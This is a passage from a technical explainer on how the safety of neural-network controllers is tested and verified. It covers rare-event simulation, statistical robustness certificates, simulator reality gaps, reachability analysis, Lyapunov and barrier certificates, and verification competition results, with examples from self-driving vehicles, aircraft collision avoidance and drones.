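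The sampler learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre. Testing the controller on fixed inputs would not show why an error at that moment matters so much. On a separate aircraft collision avoidance problem, the method's average error was 18 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for Monte Carlo.

Both failure rates were above one in 100,000, high enough for researchers to check the answer by brute force. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) likewise demonstrates its sampler on probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000. A tester estimating a rate of one in a billion could not make that check and would have to trust that the sampler had missed nothing.

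In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then weighted the results to recover the natural crash rate. They estimated that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual vehicles. NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* reports that the study varied moving objects and road geometry but not, for example, the weather. The speed-up may also shrink in busier scenes, since *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* warns that the weights can vary so much in complex scenarios that importance sampling becomes very inefficient.

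Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for failures in a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random noise disturbs its estimate of that vehicle's position. The three methods gave very different results:

| Method | Runs | Collisions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
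| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0 | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% of runs | 5.5 hours |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% of runs | 4 hours |

The two search methods also needed 1,000 training runs each. Diffusion-based sampling trains a generative model on the noise sequences that bring the truck closest to a collision, draws new sequences from the model and repeats the process. It found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied and far more probable under the noise model. Adaptive stress testing kept finding much the same pattern. Four of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

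These percentages are not crash rates for the truck, and the only bound on that rate comes from the 3/n rule. With no collisions in 2,000 random runs, the truck would crash in fewer than about 0.15 per cent of such cut-ins. This bound depends on the noise model. Warner and colleagues treat the noise as an upper limit on what an acceptable sensor would produce, but they draw it independently at every step. A real sensor with errors of the same size could be wrong in the same direction for several seconds, which is extremely unlikely in the model.

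A large number of failures can also be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of test scenarios in which 48 were logically equivalent to 4 others, differing only in objects irrelevant to the car's driving.

### Statistical certificates for fixed inputs

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying the network directly, without simulating the loop. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or scratches on the lens. The developer would then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the network meets the limit. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights.

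RoMA works on one input at a time. For an image that the network classifies correctly, it

1. creates many randomly disturbed copies within the permitted range
2. records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label on each copy
3. checks that these confidences follow a normal distribution, transforming them mathematically if they don't
4. calculates from the fitted curve how often a wrong label would cross a confidence threshold.

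gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images in one category, such as "pedestrian detected", and averages the results. It then adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average.

RoMA came within 1 per cent of exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but give no measured results for it. The method seems unable to verify that target. In a normal distribution, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size has no data, so the method would be extrapolating from the middle of the curve. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent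 confidence. At the same confidence, counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion images with no failures among them. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, and that random copies may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

Even a valid certificate of this kind would describe only single images. A camera that takes 20 frames a second produces 72,000 an hour and, as with the earlier pedestrian detector, converting errors per frame into crashes per hour depends on how the errors cluster. The certificate also covers only disturbances that the regulator listed in advance, but the controller can cause disturbances too, such as when hard braking tips the camera downwards. The certificate doesn't account for delay or for whether the car could still stop after a late detection.

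Levy and Perl's method could provide useful evidence about a vision component, and a developer can repeat it with little effort after an update. They do not claim that it covers inputs outside the agreed range, and a safety case would still need separate evidence about the whole loop.

### How simulator error is measured

All the closed-loop results above describe behaviour in a simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how driving simulations differ from reality. A simulator that is too benign produces false confidence, because failures that happen on the road never appear in it. One that is too harsh produces false alarms, and engineers waste time on problems that don't exist. A search for failures may be especially prone to false alarms, since an optimiser will exploit an error in the simulator as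 readily as one in the controller.

More runs do not help if the simulator leaves out conditions that occur on the road. Suppose the gusts in a simulator of the lane-keeping loop never exceed 0.18, whereas real gusts reach 0.25. Starting from the centre, the loop withstands any sequence of gusts up to 0.19, so every simulated run passes. After a billion runs, the 3/n rule would give a failure rate below three in a billion. But on the road, ten strong gusts in a row would push the vehicle past the point of recovery.

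Researchers measure the gap by comparing simulation with reality at four levels: sensor data, driving behaviour, the vehicle's physical response, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Of the 235 studies, 61 used measures from at least two levels and only three from all four. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that sharper simulated images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the result of a test where the car only just stops.

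The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same controller in matching simulated and real tests and count how often the verdicts differ, especially when the simulated run passes and the real one fails. This is expensive. During the development of ACAS X, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which engineers used to correct and validate their simulation tools (*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Even if all 279 had been random draws and matched the simulation perfectly, the 3/n rule would still allow a mismatch in about 1 per cent of encounters. Tests on this scale can help validate a simulator's equations and sensor models, but they are too few to confirm a simulated failure rate of one in a billion.

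### Bounding the error

If engineers can put a limit on the simulator's error, they can treat that error as another disturbance the controller has to withstand. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates such a limit for every state and action. With a stated probability, the real system's average response differs from the simulator's prediction by no more than this limit. The calculation uses samples and a limit on how quickly the error can change between them.

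In the lane-keeping loop, gusts of up to 0.12 and a simulator error of up to 0.05 per step total at most 0.17. This is less than 0.19, so the real vehicle also stays in its safe region. If the simulator error can reach 0.10, the total can reach 0.22, and a pass in simulation no longer shows that the real vehicle stays in that region.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train a controller in simulation but base its safety guarantee on data from the real environment. They approve the controller only when those data put a statistical upper limit on its expected safety cost. A poor simulator therefore makes approval slower without making it less safe. However, because the guarantee depends entirely on real data, the 3/n problem returns for very rare failures.

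### When a simulated pass means little

How good a simulator has to be depends on how engineers use it. To find faults, it only has to reproduce some of them, and engineers can check each one on the real machine. To estimate a failure rate, it also needs the right frequencies and must not omit an important cause. Common simplifications leave specific gaps:

| Simplification | What a pass leaves open |
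|---|---|
| The planner receives perfect detections | Whether perception errors cause a crash |
| Other traffic follows a recording | How other drivers react to the car |
| Physics pauses while the network computes | Whether the loop is stable with its real delay |
| A learned model generates the camera images | Whether the images are still accurate once the car leaves the recorded route |

Using several simulators helps only if they have different faults, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators does not imply that they match real driving. They cite UN guidelines that recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of virtual tests in conditions where no comparison was made. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also checks its virtual tests against physical ones, but its procedure permits idealised perception.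 A car could therefore pass those virtual tests even if its camera network fails in fog.

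## Computing every state the loop can reach

Simulation tests one run at a time, so even a billion safe runs leave other possible runs untested. Reachability analysis considers all possible runs together. The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can enter from given starting states within a given time. Tools can rarely compute this set exactly when the loop contains a neural network, so they compute a somewhat larger set that contains it, called an over-approximation. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, this proves mathematically that the modelled system can't reach one from those starting states within that time.

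Most tools repeat the same calculation at every time step:

1. Enclose the current states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over the whole shape.
3. Push the shape and the possible outputs through the plant's equations, which gives a new shape that encloses every possible next state.
4. Check whether the new shape overlaps any unsafe state.

An overlap is inconclusive because the over-approximation may have added the overlapping states. The engineer then has to compute a tighter set or look for a real failing run.

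### How computed sets blow up

Suppose the vehicle in the cubic lane-keeping loop starts between 0.4 and 0.6 from the centre. Every run from there recovers. The next state is 0.5x + 0.5x³, which rises with *x*, so applying the formula to the two ends of the interval gives the true next set, 0.232 to 0.408.

A simple tool bounds the controller and the plant separately. Over this interval, the controller's output *u* lies between about −0.192 and −0.168. The plant adds *u* to *x*, so the tool adds the two ranges and gets a lowest value of 0.4 − 0.192 = 0.208 and a highest value of 0.6 − 0.168 = 0.432. The lowest value combines the smallest *x* with the strongest push towards the centre, although that push occurs only when *x* is about 0.58. The computed set is 0.224 wide, wider than the starting interval, while the true set has shrunk to 0.176.

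The next step starts from the inflated set, so the error accumulates:

| Step | True set | Computed set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 to 0.600 | 0.400 to 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.232 to 0.408 | 0.208 to 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.122 to 0.238 | 0.032 to 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.031 to 0.064 | −0.259 to 0.374 |
| 6 | 0.008 to 0.016 | −0.606 to 0.667 |
| 8 | 0.002 to 0.004 | −0.991 to 1.052 |

At step 8 the computed set extends past 1, where the real loop would diverge, so the tool can no longer rule out a failure. In reality every vehicle is within 0.004 of the centre by then.

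With two or more variables, the shape used to enclose the states can add error. If a square of states turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. If the loop turned its states by 45 degrees at every step, and each new box were drawn around the last one after it turned, the box would be 32 times wider after ten steps, even if the true set never grew. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early tools for networks in closed loop often had large over-approximation errors.

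### Keeping the sets tight

The simplest remedy is to split the starting set. If the tool cuts the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 into ten equal pieces and handles each one separately, the combined result is 0.227 to 0.408, close to the true set. But ten pieces per variable means a million pieces for six variables and a trillion for twelve.

Another remedy is to track how the controller's output depends on the state. For *x* between 0.4 and 0.6, the controller's curve lies between the lines −0.125x − 0.125 and −0.12x − 0.12. Adding the plant's *x* puts the next state between 0.875x − 0.125 and 0.88x − 0.12. Both lines use the same *x* as the plant, so the tool no longer combines values that cannot occur together. The next state is now bounded between 0.225 and 0.408, and the computed set shrinks as the true one does.

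Bound propagation finds such lines for a whole network. The ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron, outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. When the input could be positive or negative, the neuron's graph has a bend, and the tool encloses the bend between two straight lines. It then works backwards from the network's output, replacing each neuron with its lines, until it has an upper and a lower line in terms of the network's inputs.

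CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply its successor, alpha-beta-CROWN, to control problems. The tool first searches for a counterexample, then tries a single pass of bound propagation. If that is inconclusive, it splits the region and bounds each piece. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out before the tool proves or refutes the property, it returns "unknown".

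Zonotopes reduce the wrapping effect. A zonotope is a shape made by adding several line segments in different directions to a point. In a plane it might be a parallelogram or a hexagon. Rotating or stretching a zonotope gives another zonotope, so the tool does not have to draw a larger box around it. Polynomial zonotopes can have curved sides, which suits non-linear plants better.

Taylor models use a polynomial plus an interval for whatever the polynomial leaves out. In the lane-keeping loop, the starting state can be written as 0.5 + 0.1s, where *s* runs from −1 to 1. The next state is then exactly

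0.3125 + 0.0875s + 0.0075s² + 0.0005s³

A Taylor model could keep the terms up to s² and replace the last term with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0005. This gives 0.232 to 0.408, the true set. Over many steps the full polynomial would become very large, so the tool has to cut terms repeatedly, which brings back some error.

Tools differ in how much precision they give up for speed. *Closing the Loop* introduces CLIPPER, which carries linear bounds through both the network and the plant over several time steps, but encloses the states at each step in a box. CLIPPER can split the set of states partway through a run. With the number of pieces fixed, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set. On discrete-time versions of 12 standard problems, CLIPPER produced results for ten and the zonotope tool CORA for eight. CORA was faster on the problems where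 a vehicle turns, probably because boxes fit rotating sets loosely.

### What the 2026 competition found

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. The tools CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in the 2026 category for neural networks in closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results on 12 benchmarks, including pendulums, a cruise controller, a quadrotor drone and a docking spacecraft. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than some networks that tools can analyse in isolation. The tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases as in 2025, though JuliaReach became faster.

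The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller must bring it to a target altitude within five seconds and hold it there. CORA proved that the controller does this in 33 seconds of computation. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds on the same hardware, after splitting the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only for a smaller set, with one hundredth the range in each of the six variables whose starting values vary. In *Closing the Loop*, four tools, including CORA, were inconclusive on the discrete-time version of this benchmark, and the other two did not support it.

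No tool has solved the full spacecraft docking problem, although the plant and controller are fairly simple. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed set grew rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues blame the non-linear safety requirement, a speed limit that becomes stricter as the spacecraft approaches its target. The margin is also small. In the worst corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, so a computed set even 2 per cent too large would include a violation. JuliaReach solved a version with half the range of starting velocities.

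On the single pendulum, the result depended on how the developers modelled time. The pendulum starts at an angle of 1.0 to 1.175 radians from upright, and the controller has to keep the angle between 0 and 1 from half a second to one second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach assumed that the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between, and all three proved that it meets the requirement. immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, and in that model the same network fails because a simulated run misses the deadline. *Closing the Loop* also lists the requirement as false when the plant itself moves in steps of 0.05 seconds.

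A digital controller normally samples its inputs, so the model used in the three proofs is probably the closest to real hardware. But the controller evidently has little margin on this requirement, so the proofs may not hold for a different sampling interval.

The training method can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of nearby states. CROWN-Reach's time fell from 135 to 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the second network. A developer who expects to need a proof could therefore choose a training method that makes verification easier.

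### Aircraft collision avoidance

The small networks that compress the ACAS X collision-avoidance tables became a standard test for these methods. Christensen and colleagues recount that an early verifier, Reluplex, proved ten properties of such networks in isolation. One property of this kind is that the network orders a turn when another aircraft approaches from directly ahead. Proving this does not show that the aircraft turns in time or that the network won't later reverse the order.

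In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) analysed the whole loop for two simplified, open-source systems. VerticalCAS tells a pilot to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS orders turns. For VerticalCAS, they divided the possible encounters into 653,600 cells. They used a verification tool to list every instruction the networks could give anywhere in each cell, which took 52.5 million queries and about five and a half processor-hours. They then computed where the aircraft could be one second later, marked every cell that this region touched, and repeated the process.

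The marked cells never included a near mid-air collision and eventually stopped changing, so in this case the proof covers any length of time. It assumes that the other aircraft flies level and that the pilot's acceleration stays close to the expected value. The proof still worked with deviations of 5 feet per second squared, but not with 6.

When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a three-second pilot delay, near-collisions became reachable. A pilot might still be following an old instruction to climb when the network ordered a descent. Once the aircraft had passed above the intruder, the network would change its instruction back to a climb, and the reversals would continue. With a rule against reversing more than once, they could prove safety again. For HorizontalCAS, they could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5 per cent, because in many cells the network might order a turn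 in either direction.

A failed proof of this kind might only reflect an over-approximation, but Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found actual near-collisions. They studied 45 networks from an early prototype for unmanned aircraft, working backwards from near-collisions to compute which earlier states could lead to them. They rounded the state to a grid before each decision, so they could run the network at every relevant grid point instead of bounding its output.

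Within about a minute this produced near-collisions, which also occurred when the original networks were run without rounding. The model assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who obeyed instantly and an intruder flying in a straight line, so noise or a slow pilot could not have caused them. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Bak and Tran could prove safety for the rounded system only in restricted conditions, such as when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second.

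They also ran random simulations for comparison. When the two aircraft were converging in altitude, the simulations produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions per 1.5 million runs. Across 150 million such runs, the fastest aircraft in a near-collision was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran suggest that building the rounding into the product could help certification. The network would then act like a large lookup table, and the proof would apply to the controller in use, though that controller would probably perform slightly worse.

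The ARCH-COMP benchmark is a narrower version of VerticalCAS. The intruder is about 130 feet below, and the pilot's aircraft is descending towards it. The two altitudes must differ by more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. Each instruction allows several accelerations, and the tools assumed that the pilot always chose either the middle one or the worst one:

| Starting descent, feet per second | Middle response | Worst response |
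|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases. JuliaReach ran only the four with the middle response and got the same verdicts.

The violations at the two steepest descents do not show that the network is bad. When the aircraft is 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5 feet per second, no controller could meet the requirement, because even an immediate pull-up at the strongest acceleration in the model leaves a gap of only 99.5 feet after two seconds. The requirement is also stricter than avoiding a collision, since the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation. At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on how hard the pilot pulls up, so a safety case would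 need evidence about pilots as well as the network.

### What a proof covers

A reachability proof applies to one model, one set of starting states and one length of time. In the cruise-control benchmark, for example, the car in front brakes in a fixed way, and the tools prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The proof does not cover harder braking or any time after those five seconds.

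Engineers can make the proof cover more conditions by adding disturbances to the model, including a limit on the model's error, but the computed set then grows faster. Longer runs are also difficult. In one benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, making a decision every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 in all. CORA could verify it only with a starting set 40 per cent as wide in each direction, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent decisions add too much error. Methods based on certificate functions can avoid the time limit.

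Some tools also calculate backwards from the unsafe states, which can give tighter results for part of a run. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward calculation to reduce the scaling problem. According to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, a statistical tool called GoTube builds a tube around the possible runs without accumulating error from step to step. The result holds only at a chosen level of confidence, so it is weaker than a proof that the tube contains every run.

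The software that produces the proof can also be wrong. Bak and Tran warn that rounding errors can invalidate some network verifiers' guarantees. A certifier would therefore need evidence about the tool, as with other tools that developers use to check flight software.

### Cameras in the loop

Almost all of these proofs assume that the controller receives a few measured quantities. If the controller uses a camera, the calculation must also bound every image it might receive in each state, and no simple equation gives those images. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out that engineers also can't easily state the requirement in terms of pixels.

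*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses the scene's geometry to bound how each pixel can change as objects move, then carries those bounds through the controller and the plant. The method requires a known mapping from the state to the image.

Other researchers replace the camera with a second neural network that draws the image for a given state. The verifier can treat the image network, the controller and the plant as one calculation. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that the image network adds error at every step. Its method therefore splits the starting set where the split best separates the controller's actions. The image network draws only one image per state, so it leaves out changes in lighting.

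*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the image network extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. Each input has a permitted range, and the proof covers every combination of values in those ranges at every step. It therefore covers a perception error that persists from frame to frame, provided the image network can produce the images that cause it.

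In Akinwande and colleagues' main test, a car has to brake for a stationary obstacle using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the starting distances and speeds, up to 60 metres and 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. The greyscale version used an image network from earlier work, which had left 38 per cent of the cells unresolved. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time. Most of those failures were unavoidable, because in nearly a third of the starting combinations the car is too fast or too close to stop even at the strongest braking in the model.

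For the colour version they used their own image network. After 550 processor-hours they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, leaving 1,825 unresolved, nearly all of which they had not analysed. They also replaced the original perception network with a simpler type. In a separate comparison, with about ten processor-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with a network of the original type and size. But the simpler network's average distance error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the larger one. A manufacturer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate controller and one it can verify.

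These proofs apply to the image network, which has no formal link to a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested theirs on pictures from a driving simulator and measured the resemblance only empirically. If fog or a dirty lens produces images that the network cannot generate, the proof does not apply, even if the car starts in a verified cell.

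## Proving stability and safety with certificate functions

A reachability tool follows the set of possible states step by step, and the computed set tends to grow. A certificate function avoids this problem. It assigns a number to every state, and engineers prove how that number changes in one step from any state in a region. Because the proof applies at every step, it covers runs of any length.

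### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, meets three conditions in a region around the target state:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V falls at every step until the loop reaches the target.

In their tutorial on the verification tool alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues compare V to energy. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom.

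For the cubic lane-keeping loop, x(next) = 0.5x + 0.5x³, the function V = x² works. Substituting the loop into V gives

V(next) = (0.5 + 0.5x²)² × V

so V falls exactly when x² is below 1. The state cannot leave this region, because V would have to rise. The certified region therefore runs from −1 to 1, which is the loop's true region of attraction. The simple reachability calculation, by contrast, could not rule out a failure after eight steps even when the vehicle started between 0.4 and 0.6.

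Repeating the check with the same function after each update would also detect the damage from gradual retraining, which the linear pass-or-fail check missed. If retraining lowers the linear coefficient to *k*, V falls only when x² is below 2k, so the safe region shrinks as *k* falls.

A suitable V is harder to find when there are more variables. Take the loop x(next) = 1.5y, y(next) = 0.4x. Every two steps, both variables shrink to 0.6 of their earlier values, so the loop is stable. But from x = 0, y = 1 it moves to x = 1.5, y = 0, and x² + y² rises from 1 to 2.25. The function x² + 4y² works because it falls by at least 36 per cent at every step. Failing to prove stability with one function, such as x² + y², therefore does not show that a loop is unstable.

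### Barrier functions and contraction

A barrier function B shows that a loop stays out of unsafe states. B is zero or less at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no single step of the loop can take B from zero or less to a positive value.

Gusts of up to 0.19 per step may keep the lane-keeping vehicle from ever settling at the centre, so no Lyapunov function can prove that it settles there. But these gusts cannot push it out of the approved range of 0.6 either side of the centre, so B = x² − 0.36 is a valid barrier if every deviation above 0.6 counts as unsafe. Engineers can also use barrier functions to correct a controller's actions during operation.

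Contraction means that any two nearby runs get closer together. In the lane-keeping loop, each step multiplies the gap between two nearby states by about 0.5 + 1.5x², so the gap shrinks only within about 0.58 of the centre. For example, states of 0.8 and 0.9 move to 0.656 and 0.815, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.16, although both runs eventually reach the centre. Engineers can often enlarge the region where the gap shrinks by using a metric that measures distance differently in different places.

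| Certificate | Question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | Does the loop return to its target? | Whether it passes through an unsafe state on the way |
| Barrier function | Does the loop stay out of unsafe states? | Whether it ever reaches its target |
| Contraction metric | Do different runs converge? | Whether they stay in the region where the proof holds |

One function can sometimes prove both stability and safety. In the lane-keeping loop without gusts, V = x² also proves that a vehicle starting within 0.6 of the centre stays within that distance.

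### Training a controller and its certificate together

For a neural controller, researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. A separate program can check whether the trained network meets the certificate conditions, so nobody has to trust the training that produced it.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train both networks for plants with known equations:

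1. They train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that engineers calculate from the plant's linear approximation at the target.
2. They hold the controller fixed and train the certificate to fit it.
3. They train both networks together. At regular intervals, a search starts from random states and moves towards states where V rises the most. Any violations it finds join the training data.
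4. A solver checks the whole region. If the check fails, they return to joint training and add the solver's counterexamples to the data.

During training, each sampled state adds a penalty of

max(0, V(next) − V(now) + δ)

where δ is a margin by which V should fall. A total penalty of zero proves nothing about the states between the samples, so the solver is still necessary. It divides the region into cells and calculates an upper limit on V(next) − V(now) in each. If every limit is negative, V falls throughout the region.

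Ledesma Martin and Pauli reduce the solver's work by using a network design called a PLNet, whose output always lies between two positive multiples of the squared distance from the target. This guarantees that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so the solver only has to verify that V decreases over time.

Even if V falls throughout a box, some of the box may be unsafe. From near the edge, the loop might step outside the box to a state where V is lower but nobody has verified what happens next. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the smallest value of V just outside the box and certify only the states inside the box where V is below that value. In their pendulum test, the certified region covered on average about 23 per cent of the box. They then check rings around the box, without retraining, until the solver fails on one or they reach a preset limit.

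Their two test systems, an upright pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, have only two state variables each. The controllers have 177 parameters and the neural certificates a little over 300. They compared the PLNet with other networks and with a quadratic certificate, which is a weighted sum of squares and products of the variables. The table gives the average certified area over five training runs:

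| Certificate | Pendulum, original box | Pendulum, after expansion | Path, original box | Path, after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

On path tracking, the quadratic certificate's final area was more than twice the PLNet's, and it took about half the time, so a developer should try the quadratic first. The pendulum was also easy to control, because its motor can exert 6 newton-metres, about eight times the greatest torque from gravity. The result therefore gives little indication of how well the method would work with a weak actuator.

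### The unverified zone around the target

V falls by less and less as the state approaches the target. At x = 0.001 in the lane-keeping loop, V is 0.000001 and falls by 0.00000075 in one step. A solver that works to a tolerance of one millionth can't distinguish this from no fall. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore exclude a small zone around the target from the check.

A complete proof would establish asymptotic stability, meaning that the state converges to the target. A proof that leaves out the zone can establish at most practical stability, meaning that the state gets close to the target and stays close, but may hover or circle there indefinitely.

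Even practical stability needs further conditions. If the controller could move the vehicle from inside the zone to a deviation of 0.5, the vehicle would return and might be moved out again. Engineers have to rule this out separately, for example by limiting how far the loop can move in one step from inside the zone. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's theorem about the certified region assumes that V falls everywhere except at the target, so their solver's checks do not by themselves establish all of its assumptions. Staying within a centimetre of the lane centre would be good enough for a car, but the safety case should then claim only that the car stays that close, not that it converges to the centre.

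Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, choose the excluded zone more carefully, as the set of all states where V is below a small threshold. If the solver verifies the area around this zone, every run from the certified region enters it in finite time and never leaves. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, restore the full guarantee by analysing the zone with a linear approximation, which is unreliable far from an equilibrium but is needed here only near one.

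### Larger regions and more variables

Training in a fixed box limits the size of the region a method can certify. Li and colleagues start with a small box and periodically simulate runs from the states they currently expect to recover, then enlarge the box to include the furthest points of the runs that reached the target.

They also train on a mixture of states inside and outside the estimated region of attraction. To find the region's true edge, they use a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that is 0 at the target and approaches 1 at that edge. One such function adds up the state's distance from the target over the whole future run and compresses the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the loop never returns to the target, the total is infinite and the function equals 1. Once the controller and certificate are nearly correct, they begin a second stage, in which they search for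 counterexamples and retrain to remove them.

The paper's summary gives certified regions 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those from earlier methods. This needs some qualification, because the evidence becomes weaker as the number of variables grows:

| System | State variables | Volume compared with best earlier method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simple tests | 2 | 2 to 6 times | Proof |
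| Pole on a cart | 4 | 330 times | Proof |
| Flat model of a quadrotor drone | 6 | 150,000 times | Search found no counterexample |
| Full quadrotor drone | 12 | No earlier result | Over a million simulated runs converged |

The 150,000 figure therefore describes a region that nobody has proved to be a region of attraction. For this drone, the solver could prove only that runs never leave a smaller region, and the proof took 58 hours. On the full quadrotor, longer searches often still found states where V did not fall, even though every simulated run converged. Volume ratios also grow quickly with the number of variables, so in six dimensions a region with 150,000 times the volume is only about seven times wider in each direction.

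Li and colleagues report that, on systems with two variables, their extended version of alpha-beta-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a solver that many earlier studies used. In the most extreme case, the time fell from about 11 hours to 4 seconds. With four variables, alpha-beta-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer. The faster tool has made small problems easy, but computing time still rises steeply with each added variable.

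### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools. One of the benchmarks is a set of 80 Lyapunov problems, each combining a controller, a certificate V and a model of the six-variable flat quadrotor. The tool has to show that V meets the Lyapunov conditions throughout a ring-shaped region, or find a state where it does not.

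Two tools, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. The remaining tools proved none, though two found some of the counterexamples. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, but a different group developed Vibecheck. Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI system wrote most of the code from prompts.

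The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate them, which makes the problem simpler for the tools. A proof therefore applies to an approximation of a model of the aircraft, and does not show that certifying drones is now easy.

Another benchmark tested safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. The tools had to check whether the certified region contains no unsafe states and whether the system cannot leave it. Three tools solved all 12 problems. They proved six certificates valid and refuted the other six, so training a certificate evidently does not guarantee that it is valid.

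The verification tools also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times and alpha-beta-CROWN once. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that another program can check, which would make certifiers less dependent on any one tool.

### Contraction for a drone

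A Lyapunov function proves convergence to a target fixed in advance, but a drone may have to follow a different route on each flight. With contraction, one proof can cover many routes.

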